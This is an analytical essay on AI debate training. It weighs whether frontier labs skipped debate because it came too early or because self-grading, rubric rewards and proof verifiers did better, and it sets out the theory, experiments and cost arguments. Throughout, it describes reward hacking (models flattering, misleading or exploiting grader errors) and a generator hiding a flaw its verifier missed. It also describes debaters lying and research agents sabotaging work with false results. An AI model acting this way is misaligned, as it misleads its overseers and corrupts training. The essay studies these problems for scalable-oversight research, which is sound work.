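# Whether debate is absent from AI training because it came too early or because it failed

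## How debate training works and what its absence can show

Debate is a method for training AI models in which two models argue before a judge weaker than either, and the training rewards the model that the judge declares the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI, as a way to supervise models on questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. A reviewer who cannot tell whether a long answer is right may still see which of two opponents has caught the other in a mistake. Eight years later, there is no public report of a frontier developer (one of the few companies that build the most capable models) training a released model this way.

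That absence has two possible explanations. One is that debate came too early, since it was meant for answers that people cannot check, and until recently models produced few of those. The other is that researchers tried it and simpler methods did better. If debate was premature, it is worth maintaining working code, keeping a few people who know how the training goes wrong, and storing human verdicts from which to build judges. If it failed, none of this is worth doing, and the money should go to something that works.

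Whether debate came too early or failed matters most for AI systems that do AI research. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out the argument a company might one day make to show that its AI research agent is not sabotaging the work, for instance by producing false results. The argument relies mainly on debate training. They did not believe that anyone could yet make it convincingly, because it still lacked a guarantee that the models explore every strategy that would earn them reward, a form of debate that withstands obfuscated arguments (long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate), and sufficiently reliable human verdicts. In a post under the same title, the alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, based one of its research agendas on closing these gaps. The team is betting that debate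 has not already failed.

### The debate game

Debate training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. In debate training, the score comes from the judge's verdict. Two finished models can also argue to improve a single answer, but this isn't debate training because the argument doesn't change the models.

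In the simplest version of the game, two debaters receive the same question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads all of this and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. That debater wins. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so they cannot both gain by agreeing on a falsehood.

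Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look right. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of objection and reply instead of listing the merits of every destination, and a debater who abandons a refuted point for a new one (say, by switching to Hawaii) loses. Debates can therefore stay short even when there are a huge number of relevant arguments.

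Both debaters are normally copies of one model playing against itself, a method that had already produced superhuman programs for Go and chess. The opponent improves along with the model, so the task gets harder at the pace the model can learn. After training, the debate is no longer necessary, and the model gives only its opening answer to a user's question.

Many later experiments divide the roles unequally, with a proposer giving an answer and a critic attacking or assessing it. Some also require one debater to defend a falsehood, whereas in the 2018 game each debater picks its own position, in the hope that the true one is easier to defend.

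That hope rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, a debater facing a competent opponent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Debaters still have to learn that strategy in training and keep to it. The researchers worried about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose for a while to a version that has gone back to lying. They also worried about people who believe what they already want to believe, whatever the debaters show them.

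### How much a weak judge can settle

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. In this theory, a fast procedure H, which reads text and returns yes or no, stands in for the human judge. Alone, H can answer only the questions it can work out for itself. If a single model may supply an answer x for H to check, H can handle every question q for which some x gives H(q, x) = yes. The model may then be far better than the judge at finding solutions, but the judge must still recognise a good one, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

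With a critic, the condition becomes that there is an answer x such that, for every objection y, H(q, x, y) = yes. The judge now only has to recognise whether a particular objection succeeds, rather than recognise a good answer unaided. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" in front of H and lets the same judge decide harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question (formally, as a polynomial in it), perfect play settles every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

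In one of the 2018 examples, the question is how many prime numbers lie below roughly a billion, which is far too many numbers for a judge to test. The proposer states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, at least one half has a false count, and the critic says which. The proposer splits that half again, the critic picks again, and after about thirty halvings they disagree over a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and test that number for primality. A proposer who gave the true total cannot lose, but a perfect critic will always beat one who lied.

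This depends on a perfect critic, because the critic has to know which half hides the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) noted in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original framework assumed an honest debater able to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real model could do. They designed new versions of the game in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even when the dishonest side may use exponentially many. These theorems still concern what perfect players would do, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) criticizes the literature for ignoring how a model comes to learn the right answers. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results only analogies.

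### The experiment with images

Dialogue systems in 2018 were too poor for debates in ordinary language, so the first experiment used pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that never received a whole picture. The researchers had trained it to recognise digits from a few lit pixels picked at random, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four.

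In the debate, both players saw the full image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each declared its digit at the start. They then took turns revealing a pixel until the judge had six (or four), and the judge picked whichever declared digit fitted the pixels better. Neither player could misreport a pixel, though the liar could choose misleading ones. The honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. This was a demanding test, because the liar won an image if any of the nine possible false digits succeeded. When the liar did not have to commit in advance, and so could wait to see which wrong digit the pixels suited, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

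These debaters were not trained at all. A search program of the kind used for Go chose each move by trying 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge. The result is therefore evidence that strong play favours honesty in this small game, but it does not show whether training would produce strong play. The comparison with random pixels is also generous to debate. A single honest adviser who chose which pixels to show would presumably have beaten random ones too, so part of the gain may have nothing to do with having an opponent.

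Later researchers dealt with this second problem by adding a comparison called consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer before the judge, who may ask questions, and no opponent replies. If debate does no better than consultancy, adding the opponent hasn't helped. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits consultancy to work by Michael and colleagues in 2023, and a first-hand account in *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes how researchers introduced it in experiments for which they hired half of New York University's debate team.

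### Cheaper ways to set the reward

Consultancy serves as a baseline in experiments, but in AI labs debate would have to replace methods that are simpler and cheaper. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answer against a known result, or runs its code against tests, and rewards a pass. With AI feedback, a model judge reads the answer and scores it without hearing from an opponent. AI feedback appeals mainly because it needs no answer key and works on almost any task.

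Its great weakness is reward hacking, in which the model raises its reward by exploiting the grader's errors instead of doing the task better. If a judge gives high marks to confident prose, training will produce confident prose, whether or not the answers improve. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study that did train models by debate, list flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the habits that faulty grading tends to reward. Here debate has something to offer, since a critic earns its own reward by pointing out what the judge would have missed. (A critic can also hack the judge, which is a serious matter for any laboratory thinking of using one.)

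Debate offers almost no advantage over verifiable rewards because, as Kenton and colleagues note, anyone who had the correct answers would simply train on them. The case for debate is limited to tasks whose answers neither a program nor an affordable human reviewer can reliably grade. Kenton and colleagues' examples include summaries of very long documents or of a coding agent's activity, open-ended research, and trade-offs between competing values. The view that debate came too early depends on how often laboratories need to train on such tasks.

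### What is publicly known

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) contains the most direct recent statement about production use. It reports "no documented case" of frontier laboratories using in production protocols designed to let limited human oversight supervise more capable systems, including debate. The statement is one sentence in the related-work review of a paper on another subject. It is good evidence of what well-read outsiders know, but much weaker evidence of what laboratories do.

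Laboratories have studied debate. Anthropic had a programme in 2023, and the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* sets out its plan to show success first in inference-only tests, in which models debate but do not learn from the outcome, then train debaters by reinforcement learning, and then train the debaters and the judge in parallel. Google DeepMind ran the training study already mentioned. Neither the update nor the study reports using debate to train a model that customers use.

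The nearest commercial use I would count is on the data side, if it counts at all.

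## The case that debate was too early

The prematurity view explains debate's absence from released models without assuming the method is flawed. Debate can help only when the judge would otherwise reach the wrong verdict. Between 2018 and about 2025, laboratories mostly trained models on answers that people could assess by reading or programs could test. Adding an opponent to argue against each answer would have made training more expensive and changed few verdicts, so laboratories were right to leave debate out.

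Several researchers hold parts of this view, though they usually discuss scalable oversight as a whole, which includes debate and any other method for supervising models on work people can't reliably assess unaided. If nobody needed scalable oversight in 2023, nobody needed debate either, but laboratories that need scalable oversight now could still choose another method.

### How much a judge leaves to gain

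The argument depends on headroom, the share of verdicts that a judge gets wrong without help. In an invented example, one judge is right 98% of the time without help, and another, who faces harder questions, is right 65% of the time. Debate can raise the first judge's accuracy by at most two percentage points and the second's by at most 35, yet the opponent's arguments take as much work to produce and read in both cases.

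Suppose that debate corrects half of each judge's mistakes and adds $1 to the cost of each verdict. Over 1,000 verdicts, the first judge makes 20 mistakes, so the laboratory pays $1,000 to correct 10 of them, or $100 each. The second judge makes 350 mistakes, so the same $1,000 corrects 175 of them, at less than $6 each.

Debate can also do harm, because a skilled liar may talk a judge out of a correct verdict. If debate overturned 2% of correct verdicts, the first judge would lose about 20 of them and gain 10, ending up less accurate than without debate. The second would lose 13 and gain 175. In general, if a judge's unaided accuracy is a, and debate corrects a share f of the mistakes and overturns a share h of the correct verdicts, then accuracy changes by f(1 − a) − ha. A disappointing result with a strong judge is therefore weak evidence of what debate would do for a weak one.

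This calculation uses the same f for both judges, which may overstate the benefit of debate. A judge who struggles with the questions may also struggle to follow the arguments about them. Headroom limits how much debate can help, and the actual benefit could be much smaller.

However, 98% accuracy can be much worse for training than it sounds. Suppose a model attempts a hard task 1,000 times and succeeds 10 times. A judge who grades 98% of attempts correctly will pass about 10 good attempts and 20 bad ones, so about two-thirds of the attempts that training rewards are failures. The view that debate came too early is therefore strongest for tasks that a program could check or that models already did well, and weaker for tasks where successes were rare and a fallible person or model gave the grades.

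### Who thought that oversight could wait

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025), who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, asked whether developers had yet run into the problem of overseeing systems smarter than themselves, and answered "no, not really!" Reviewers could still read a record of what a model had done and tell whether something was wrong. Help from another model was useful only because some records were long, and humans could still understand everything in them. A reviewer who is only short of time may need no more help than a list of possible faults.

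Jan Leike puts the limit of human feedback in much the same place. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, argued that the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not rise as AI improves. He expected human feedback to work well on tasks below that level of difficulty and to start failing above it. By January 2026 he was leading alignment science at Anthropic, and Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, wrote that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what models produced. Even *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 complaint about how few people were preparing for superhuman models, granted that human ratings worked well for the models of that time.

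As Anthropic employees, Hubinger and Leike have an interest in believing that they can supervise Anthropic's models, but both were warning that the hard part still lay ahead. A better objection is that supervision may already have been failing unnoticed. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on large tasks and tasks that are hard to check with a program. Training would produce this pattern if graders could not find the faults, or if they could have but nobody paid them to look.

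### Debaters who could not yet debate

Debate may also have been early because the models were too weak to argue well. This is clearest in Sam Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, from around the end of 2023, which explained why he and colleagues at Anthropic and New York University were working on debate. He said they wanted reliable answers to "factual questions that no human could otherwise answer", such as which molecules to try against a new disease. He called debate a "last resort" for verifying safety or checking that other methods of getting truthful answers worked, and he didn't intend to put it in front of ordinary users. He expected a successful debate to come close to a proof, which would make it long and very expensive.

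In the experiments Bowman described, the researchers had to artificially limit what judges could read to give debate room to help. The questions were about long stories, and a judge could have answered them by reading the story, so the researchers showed judges only the excerpts that debaters quoted. In a long enough debate, the debaters would end up quoting the whole story, and the judge could ignore the arguments. The researchers also began with human debaters because models could barely manage the task.

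Bowman's colleagues wrote GPQA to get a more natural gap. It is a set of graduate-level science questions that people trained in a different science usually get wrong, even after searching the web for half an hour or more. Judges would need help with these questions, but GPT-4 with web search answered only 39% correctly, and Bowman said that models at the time weren't good enough to debate them. So in 2023, models could debate only questions that judges could have answered themselves with the text in front of them, not yet those where judges needed an expert.

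*Empirical Progress on Debate* draws the same lesson from the experiment with student debaters and recommends debate for hard tasks "once the models are strong enough for this to matter". Hubinger wrote in 2025 that models were perhaps only now capable enough to get scalable oversight "off the ground". This reason for thinking debate was too early will eventually stop applying, because debaters improve with every new model.

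Bowman did name one immediate use for debate. He thought that raters would be less likely to reward flattery if they could first find out how the model understood the situation. Ordinary training in 2023 already had the problem of rewarding flattery, which counts against the claim that laboratories had nothing to gain from debate, though a simpler remedy might have been enough.

### When the need begins

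The people who think scalable oversight will be necessary disagree about when. UK AISI began preparing in 2025 because it expects that people will often be unable to efficiently judge a superhuman system's behaviour, or even the system's own justification for it. The AI research agent in its safety argument would work on questions that take a person 5 to 15 days. The institute said it was starting early because scalable oversight might become part of how AI systems do alignment research, and because people who understand alignment better will be better at evaluating the solutions those systems propose. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the institute's approach, describes breaking the safety argument into precise statements and tests that many researchers can work on in parallel. That work is useful only if researchers finish it before laboratories depend on its results.

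*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper, argues that as soon as laboratories hand alignment research to AI agents, those agents must learn to do hard-to-check tasks reliably. It describes two leading ways to teach them. One is scalable oversight, and the other is to train them on tasks that people can check and hope that the good behaviour carries over.

Leike thinks the need for debate may come later than that. He argues that researchers can already score progress in many areas of alignment, for example by having one model probe another for bad behaviour and a third model grade the results. He also expects alignment researchers to understand what a human-level AI researcher is doing, since it would be working in their own field. If he is right, laboratories could automate a good deal of research before they need debate.

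But Leike also reported that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight for hard-to-check tasks and made little progress. He said the team did not really know why. Its best guess was that reasoning didn't help on the tasks for which it had known answers. Debaters would have little to argue about on such tasks, so the trial may not have been a fair test of the methods. Leike did not say whether debate was one of those methods. Still, the result is some evidence for the failure view, because a well-funded laboratory looked for gains on the right kind of task and did not find them.

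Two of debate's three inventors also spoke about timing in 2026. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, the interviewer, Reed, asked Irving, now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind planned to deal with misaligned superintelligence. Irving guessed that all three would combine character training, "some version of scalable oversight" and a lot of monitoring. By character training he meant teaching a model good general dispositions, and by scalable oversight he meant models supervising themselves, so that supervision kept pace as they got stronger. His answer suggests he thinks the companies expect to need scalable oversight, but not that he thinks they have settled on debate.

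Three sources on Paul Christiano's position are easy to overread, since none of them shows him endorsing or rejecting debate. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduced an interview with him by reporting that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help "up till the next few model generations". The words are Patel's, and they don't mention debate. A better grader might be a judge helped by a critic or a stronger model judging alone. A month earlier, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano told reporters that training on human feedback "will probably break down at some point" and that it was unclear which alternative would succeed. In his Hinton Lectures that November, he called the existing fixes "promising but partial".

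Christiano's view does affect how long a laboratory can safely wait to work on debate. Patel reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. If that is even roughly right, the next few model generations could go by very quickly, and a laboratory that put off all work on debate until it clearly needed it might have no time to get it working.

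### Whether "not yet" can be tested

Anyone can defend an unused method by saying its time hasn't come. In 2023 Bowman was waiting for better models. In 2025 Hubinger thought the problem had still not really arrived, and in 2026 Leike was still describing conditions as easy mode. Over those years models went from struggling with reading comprehension to writing, by Leike's account, almost all of his team's research code. A sceptic may fairly ask what would create a need for debate if that much progress did not.

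The sceptic can go further, because the meaning of "people can check" has changed. Leike reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, now does most of the transcript reading for his team. Reviewers increasingly need a model's help to understand another model's work, and that help gets better as models improve. If assistants keep up, people may always be able to check. If assistants fall behind, people may not notice, because work looks good to reviewers who can't detect its faults. Laboratories could then go on sincerely reporting that they can check their models' answers long after they no longer can.

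Leike's 2023 talk describes a partial remedy. Researchers take a model's response to a real request and make a second version with a subtle flaw added. They show each reviewer one version at random, with or without assistance, and ask whether it contains the flaw. Because the researchers planted the flaw, they know the correct answer even when nobody could have graded the original response. If unaided reviewers catch nearly every flaw, assistance has little room to help. If unaided reviewers miss half the flaws and assisted reviewers miss few, there was room for improvement and the assistance helped.

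A member of Leike's audience objected that an assistant might learn to spot signs of tampering instead of the mistake itself. Leike agreed that the planted flaws would have to resemble natural ones and that this could be difficult. The test also can't cover kinds of error that nobody knows how to plant. But it replaces a reviewer's confidence with a measured error rate, which a laboratory could track from one model to the next. When Leike's group tried the approach on summaries, reviewers found more flaws when they had model-written critiques. He called the effect subtle for now and hoped it would grow.

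If debate came too early, its benefit should also grow as the judge gets weaker, up to a point. Researchers can test this by keeping the debaters and questions fixed, substituting weaker judges, and comparing debate with consultancy and with the judge alone. Bowman accepted that debate fails when even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. A defender of debate could therefore blame every poor result on a judge who was too weak. To prevent that, before running the experiment, researchers should test whether each judge can assess single steps of an argument and decide which judges are good enough to count.

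A further prediction is that debate's advantage over AI feedback will grow as training goes on. Through reward hacking, the model makes more of the mistakes that the judge misses, so the judge becomes less accurate on the answers it sees. With AI feedback, the judge's scores should keep rising while the true quality of the answers levels off or falls, whereas with debate, scores and quality should stay closer together. Researchers can test this on questions whose answers they know but hide from the judge. If the prediction is right, short training runs and inference-only tests will understate the benefit of debate.

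Several findings would refute the view that debate becomes valuable once tasks are hard enough. The most damaging would be that debate training does no better than AI feedback with the same resources, even on a task where the judge alone does little better than guessing but can follow individual steps, and where the debaters know the subject well. Easy tasks and weak debaters could then no longer explain debate's failure to help. Reward hacking that grew just as fast with a critic as without one over a long training run would also count heavily against the view. If debate helped strong and weak judges equally, the judge's room for improvement would not explain its benefits, and the extra computation used for each answer would be a likelier explanation.

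None of these experiments can show why laboratories left debate out. Internal records could, if they showed that a company had trained on hard-to-check tasks before 2025, tried debate on them and dropped it because the results were poor. Companies may also have neglected debate. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer for *No, alignment isn't solved* that basic scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, although developers had put less effort into it than he had hoped. Neglect fits the view that debate came too early, because a laboratory has little reason to invest in a method it doesn't yet need, but it fits equally well with the possibility that debate was useful all along and nobody found the time.

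## The case that simpler methods beat debate

The view that debate failed because simpler methods did better rests on the claim that hard-to-check tasks were never as rare as the view that debate came too early supposes. By 2025 developers were training models to write stories and research reports, carry out long jobs with software tools, and make only claims they had evidence for. They chose rewards for this work that did not involve debaters.

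Few people argue in print that simpler methods beat debate. Most of the support comes from the choices that developers describe in technical reports, especially those of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies that publish their training methods in some detail. Neither company compares the rewards it describes with debate. The reports are evidence that developers could manage without debate, which is weaker than evidence that debate performed worse.

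### Models that grade their own answers

Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training methods for several kinds of hard-to-check task. For long jobs with tools, a model judge compares each run with a written list of success criteria, and Moonshot keeps only the passing runs as training examples. For one narrow part of honesty, Moonshot trained a separate judge to check answers sentence by sentence and flag factual claims that the supplied material does not support. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 grades itself. Moonshot's post on its Kimi site uses writing a research report as its example of a task that a program can't verify, and describes the same self-grading as the solution.

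Self-grading is a form of AI feedback against written principles, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022. K2 writes several answers to a request, compares them in pairs, and ranks them by three sets of criteria: the values Moonshot wants its assistant to have, rules meant to prevent reward hacking, and standards that staff wrote for particular kinds of request. Training moves the model towards the answers that scored above average for that request.

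The main requirements are the criteria, some preference data to get the critic started, and the comparisons, but there is no opponent to train. The comparisons add up, since comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 readings.

A critic's judgement could easily drift without correction, so Moonshot keeps updating K2's critic on tasks with known answers. It expects better judgement on those tasks to carry over to tasks without known answers. Moonshot credits the method as a whole with broad improvements, from creative writing to complex reasoning, but its description of the method includes no test that isolates the critic's contribution.

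DeepSeek took self-grading further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks it calls hard to verify, it dropped the usual separate scoring model, which learns from many human ratings. Instead, the model being trained scores answers against rubrics (lists of criteria), and reinforcement learning improves both its scoring and its answers. DeepSeek describes the scoring as highly robust and says the method needed few human annotations. A company trying to limit costs would struggle to find a better method, because the judge improves along with the model.

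Those savings would attract developers whether or not the grading was sound. A model that misses a mistake while writing may well miss it again while grading, and the reward will then look good despite the mistake. An opponent copied from the same model could miss it too, though it would be rewarded for finding mistakes. Self-grading also removes debate's weaker judge, which people might have independent reasons to trust.

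### Rubrics and their loopholes

A rubric turns a vague standard into criteria that a judge can mark as met or not met. If criterion k has weight w_k, and s_k is 1 when the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k.

Suppose the task is to summarise a drug trial, and the rubric gives 5 points for the main result, 3 for the side effects and 2 for the number of patients. A summary that leaves out only the side effects earns 7 out of 10, or 0.7. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a single call to the judge marks the whole rubric, so grading can take little compute.

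Writing the lists is harder, since each request usually needs its own. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model gather outside evidence on what a good answer would contain before it writes the criteria. The model being trained can write its own rubrics, and this gave the best overall results in the third round with only 1,000 to 3,000 training examples.

*PaperGym* (2026) applies rubrics to research judgement, one of the tasks for which supporters of debate most expect to need debate. Its 20,000 training examples are requests for research plans, with criteria covering both the new method and the experiments that would test it. After training on these examples, a model with 8 billion parameters outscored the far larger Kimi K2.6 on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions. This is good evidence that rubrics can improve a model's scores on research tasks,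 but not that the plans would have led to good research.

Rubric graders are also open to reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions with either a weak, cheap judge or a stronger, more expensive one. Every 25 training steps, they used three frontier models to check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied. They counted the judge's credit for a criterion as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

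With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel judged that most of what the model was newly rewarded for was missing from its answers. On a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the share of wrong credits stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend, and the benchmark score kept improving until the end of training.

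This supports the view that debate failed, because a better judge removed most of the problem without an opponent. But some of the problem remained. Judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger judge, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content, which a model can add while making the answer worse.

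In debate, a critic can raise objections that the rubric leaves out, which might help here. But the judges without a rubric noticed the decline without a critic. Adding an overall judgement to the rubric score might therefore be enough, and it would cost less than training a critic.

Researchers have already proposed several simple repairs. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) first trains the grader to match the median of several frontier models' scores. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses adversarial search to find and repair faulty rubrics before training starts. *Reward Engine* (2026) tests a reward against counterexamples, checks each repair against all earlier cases, and then keeps the resulting reward fixed while it is in use.

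Like debate, *RubricArmor* and *Reward Engine* use adversarial pressure, but they direct it at the grader and finish early. That is simpler and probably more stable than having two models compete throughout training. But a frozen grader can't adapt to a trick the model discovers later, whereas an opponent can learn to point it out. Later tricks may also be hard to notice. Hacks in ordinary training are often subtle and mix several biases, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to tell when a model began to exploit them.

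### Verifiers that grade the reasoning

DeepSeek's work on mathematical proofs comes closer to debate. A program can check a final number, but a proof written in ordinary language doesn't have one, and a model may reach a correct result by bad reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier to read a proof, list its faults and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. They then used these scores to reward a second model, the generator, for writing proofs.

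The verifier learned from proofs that mathematicians had scored. Its basic reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematician's score and s′ is the verifier's. For example, a verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the mathematician scored 0 gets a reward of 0.5.

The verifier could still earn this reward if it gave a bad proof the correct low score but listed faults that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore added another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. After they included the meta-verifier's rating in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores stayed just as accurate. The meta-verifier also produced those quality ratings, so they are not an independent measure.

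The generator must also assess its own proof. If it follows the required format, its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. For a worthless proof, which the verifier scores 0, the reward is 0.24 if the self-assessment rates the proof as worthless and explains its faults well, and 0 if it rates the proof as perfect. This is an advantage over debate, where a debater normally loses by conceding that its answer is wrong.

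The advantage disappears when the verifier makes the mistake. If the generator detects a fatal flaw in its proof but the verifier misses it and scores the proof 1, the generator can earn the full reward of 1 by leaving the flaw out of its self-assessment. It would earn only 0.76 if it reported the flaw and gave itself 0, because its score would disagree with the verifier's. In debate, a critic that detected the flaw would be rewarded for explaining it, provided the judge could follow the explanation.

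Generator-verifier training is a partial form of debate. One model produces work and another searches it for faults, but the two never argue before a judge, and the verifier is rewarded for matching a known score rather than for defeating the generator. This makes the verifier less likely to attack good work just to win, but it requires someone to supply the scores, which mathematicians could do in this case.

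Shao and colleagues reduced their need for mathematicians by having the system label new proofs automatically in the last two rounds of training. The system analysed each proof many separate times, ran further checks on any faults these analyses reported, and marked the proof as correct if no fault was confirmed. Shao and colleagues say these labels agreed well with expert judgement.

Repeated checking works when each attempt has some chance of finding the flaw. If each analysis has a 10% chance, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about once in 850 cases. If the verifier can't detect that kind of flaw at all, 64 analyses are no better than one, and the system will add the bad proof to its training data as a good one.

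Expert graders found that DeepSeekMath-V2 had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation, since the search for each problem began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses before any revision. Still, a laboratory successfully trained a critic for a demanding kind of reasoning without using debate.

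### Whether laboratories already use the useful part of debate

A milder version of the failure view is that debate had one good idea, a critic or verifier that examines the author's work, and that developers adopted it and left the rest. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives this some support, since a single critique provided most of debate's benefit in its inference-only tests. OpenAI had already built critic models that helped people find flaws in summaries in 2022 and in code in 2024, though the critics sometimes flagged problems that didn't exist.

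Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, comes closest to stating the milder view. In November 2025 Patel asked him why no public proposals showed self-play working for language models. Sutskever replied that past forms of competition between agents taught only a narrow set of skills, such as negotiation and strategy. He still thought that self-play "did find a home, but just in a different form". His examples were debate, prover-verifier setups (in which one model produces solutions and another checks them), and model judges with an incentive to find mistakes.

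Sutskever listed debate among the methods that had found a use, though he said only that he believed people were working this way and didn't name a company. His remark supports the milder view if verifiers and judges account for most of that use. This seems likely from the published reports, but he didn't claim it.

There is also a dispute about how closely judging with a critic resembles debate. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the critic agree with the proposer, and both can win. A commenter named Julian objected under the post that this "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some extra help. He thought that research on scalable oversight should test debaters who are really opposed. The researchers accepted that their version was not adversarial and said they hoped to train models with both adversarial and non-adversarial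 versions.

I think Julian is right that these are different methods, but that doesn't settle which one a laboratory should choose. A critic that is free to agree has less reason than an opponent to invent objections, but also less reason to search for a flaw that the author is hiding. If models rarely hide flaws they know about, laboratories lose little by choosing the friendlier critic, and the milder view is probably correct for those models. That view is much less convincing if training has taught the author to exploit its grader.

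### What the same compute could buy

The opportunity-cost argument is that, even if debate is useful, a laboratory might improve the reward more by spending the same money and computation on the judge. The laboratory could use a larger judge, let it reason for longer, give it tools to run code or search for evidence, or take the majority of several verdicts. The people who would build a debate system could also spend that time writing better rubrics.

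Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time, and adding a critic takes as much compute as two more verdicts from the judge. If three verdicts have independent errors, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. Suppose also that the critic causes the judge to abandon 2% of its correct verdicts. By the formula given earlier for debate's effect on accuracy, the critic must then get the judge to correct 56% of its mistakes to match the majority vote. Comparing debate with a single verdict would not show whether it meets that high standard.

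But verdicts from the same model tend to share mistakes. If they share all of them, the vote is still right only 80% of the time, and the critic does better if it corrects more than 8% of the mistakes. Reward hacking tends to make shared mistakes more common, because exploiting an error the judge makes every time earns reward more reliably than exploiting one it makes occasionally. Extra verdicts should therefore become less useful as training goes on, unless they come from judges with different weaknesses.

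Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that money is better spent on a larger judge than on debate. But their judge was much larger than the model it graded, and they could use frontier models to check its work. A company training the most capable model in the world has no stronger judge to use. It can give its best existing model more time to judge, or let the new model grade itself as DeepSeek does, and both may work well for years. The opportunity-cost argument is strongest for the many models that are not at the frontier. For frontier models, it depends on how far extra thinking and better tools can make up for a judge that is no more capable than the model it grades.

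## Whether AI answers have outrun human checking

A frontier developer can manage without debate as long as it has another way to grade its models' answers well enough. A program can grade the answers to some training tasks, as with verifiable rewards. For other tasks, such as writing a short summary or replying to a customer, people can tell good answers from bad at a cost the developer can afford. Debate has the most to offer on the remaining tasks, which are hard to check. If debate came too early, these tasks must have made up little of training until recently, and their share must now be growing.

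Whether people can check AI answers depends on cost as well as ability. Suppose a training run produces 100,000 answers that need grades. Ordinary raters at $2 an answer would cost $200,000, which a large company can easily afford. If each answer is a research paper that takes an expert three days to assess at $1,000 a day, grading them all would cost $300 million. An expert could judge any one of these papers, but the company could hardly pay experts to judge them all, so the task is hard to check for training purposes.

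The company could instead let a model grade every paper and pay experts $3 million to regrade a random 1,000 of them. It would then know roughly how often the model's grades were wrong. But the other 99,000 grades would contain about the same proportion of mistakes, and the company would still train on them.

Moonshot and DeepSeek already train on hard-to-check tasks, which casts doubt on the idea that such tasks were negligible. But their reports don't include the share of training spent on these tasks. The best evidence of growth is indirect and comes from what models now produce.

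### More proofs than referees
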